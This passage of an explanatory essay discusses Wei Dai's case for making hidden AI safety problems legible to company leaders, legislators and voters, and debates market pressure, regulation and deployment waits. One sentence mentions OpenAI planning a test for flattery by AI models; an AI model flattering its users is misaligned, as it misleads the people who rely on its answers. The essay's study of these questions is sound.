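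Anyone who dismisses Dai's worry on the grounds that leaders never wait can't consistently recommend explaining hidden problems to make them wait. The selective version of the objection leaves some room for that recommendation, because leaders might wait for a newly explained danger of the kind they already take seriously. They would probably delay a launch over a hidden route to a biological attack, but probably not over a flaw in how people reason about ethics.

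Making a problem legible can also help when no one delays deployment. It can attract researchers and money, and it can lead a developer to add a test, as OpenAI planned to do for flattery. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai treats faster progress on the problems as secondary. His main aim is to make it less likely that anyone develops or deploys advanced AI while company leaders, officials or voters don't know about an important problem. If leaders would deploy it anyway, recruiting more researchers is a better reason to explain the problem.

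A critic in the same discussion no longer believed that persuading leaders would work, because a leader who wanted to slow down would face pressure from investors and either be replaced or fall behind competitors. The critic pointed out that several AI companies began with leaders who were very worried about safety, yet market pressure led them to race anyway. Another participant answered that these leaders don't want to lose control of AI, since they would suffer too, and would gladly accept a solution if someone gave them one. Both could be right. A leader may adopt a finished solution that requires little sacrifice but still refuse to wait a year for one, which would favour the kind of research that Shlegeris recommends.

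The critic wanted to weaken the big developers from outside, through protests, lawsuits and social pressure on their workers, and to spread control of AI more widely. Dai objected that many smaller developers would still compete with one another, so spreading control could leave the problem in place or make it worse. In his view, safety requires overriding the market, for example through regulation or international agreements.

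That makes it more important for legislators to understand the problems. A legislature that learns of a hidden danger can make every developer wait, while a chief executive can delay only one company's model, perhaps by a few weeks. *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022) had already urged more alignment researchers to try to gain time instead of doing technical work, partly by explaining the risk better. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that he was quite a bit more pessimistic. Dai acknowledges that his explanations have had little reach beyond LessWrong, and suggests that someone better at public communication could do more.

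Dai also thinks leaders need to learn the more general lesson that they shouldn't deploy a system just because the problems they know about look solved. A government that accepted this might require a fixed wait like the one Amodei proposed. If it instead made every developer wait until the known problems were solved, explaining a hidden problem would delay deployment much longer than it does now, but p would rise for every problem on the government's list.
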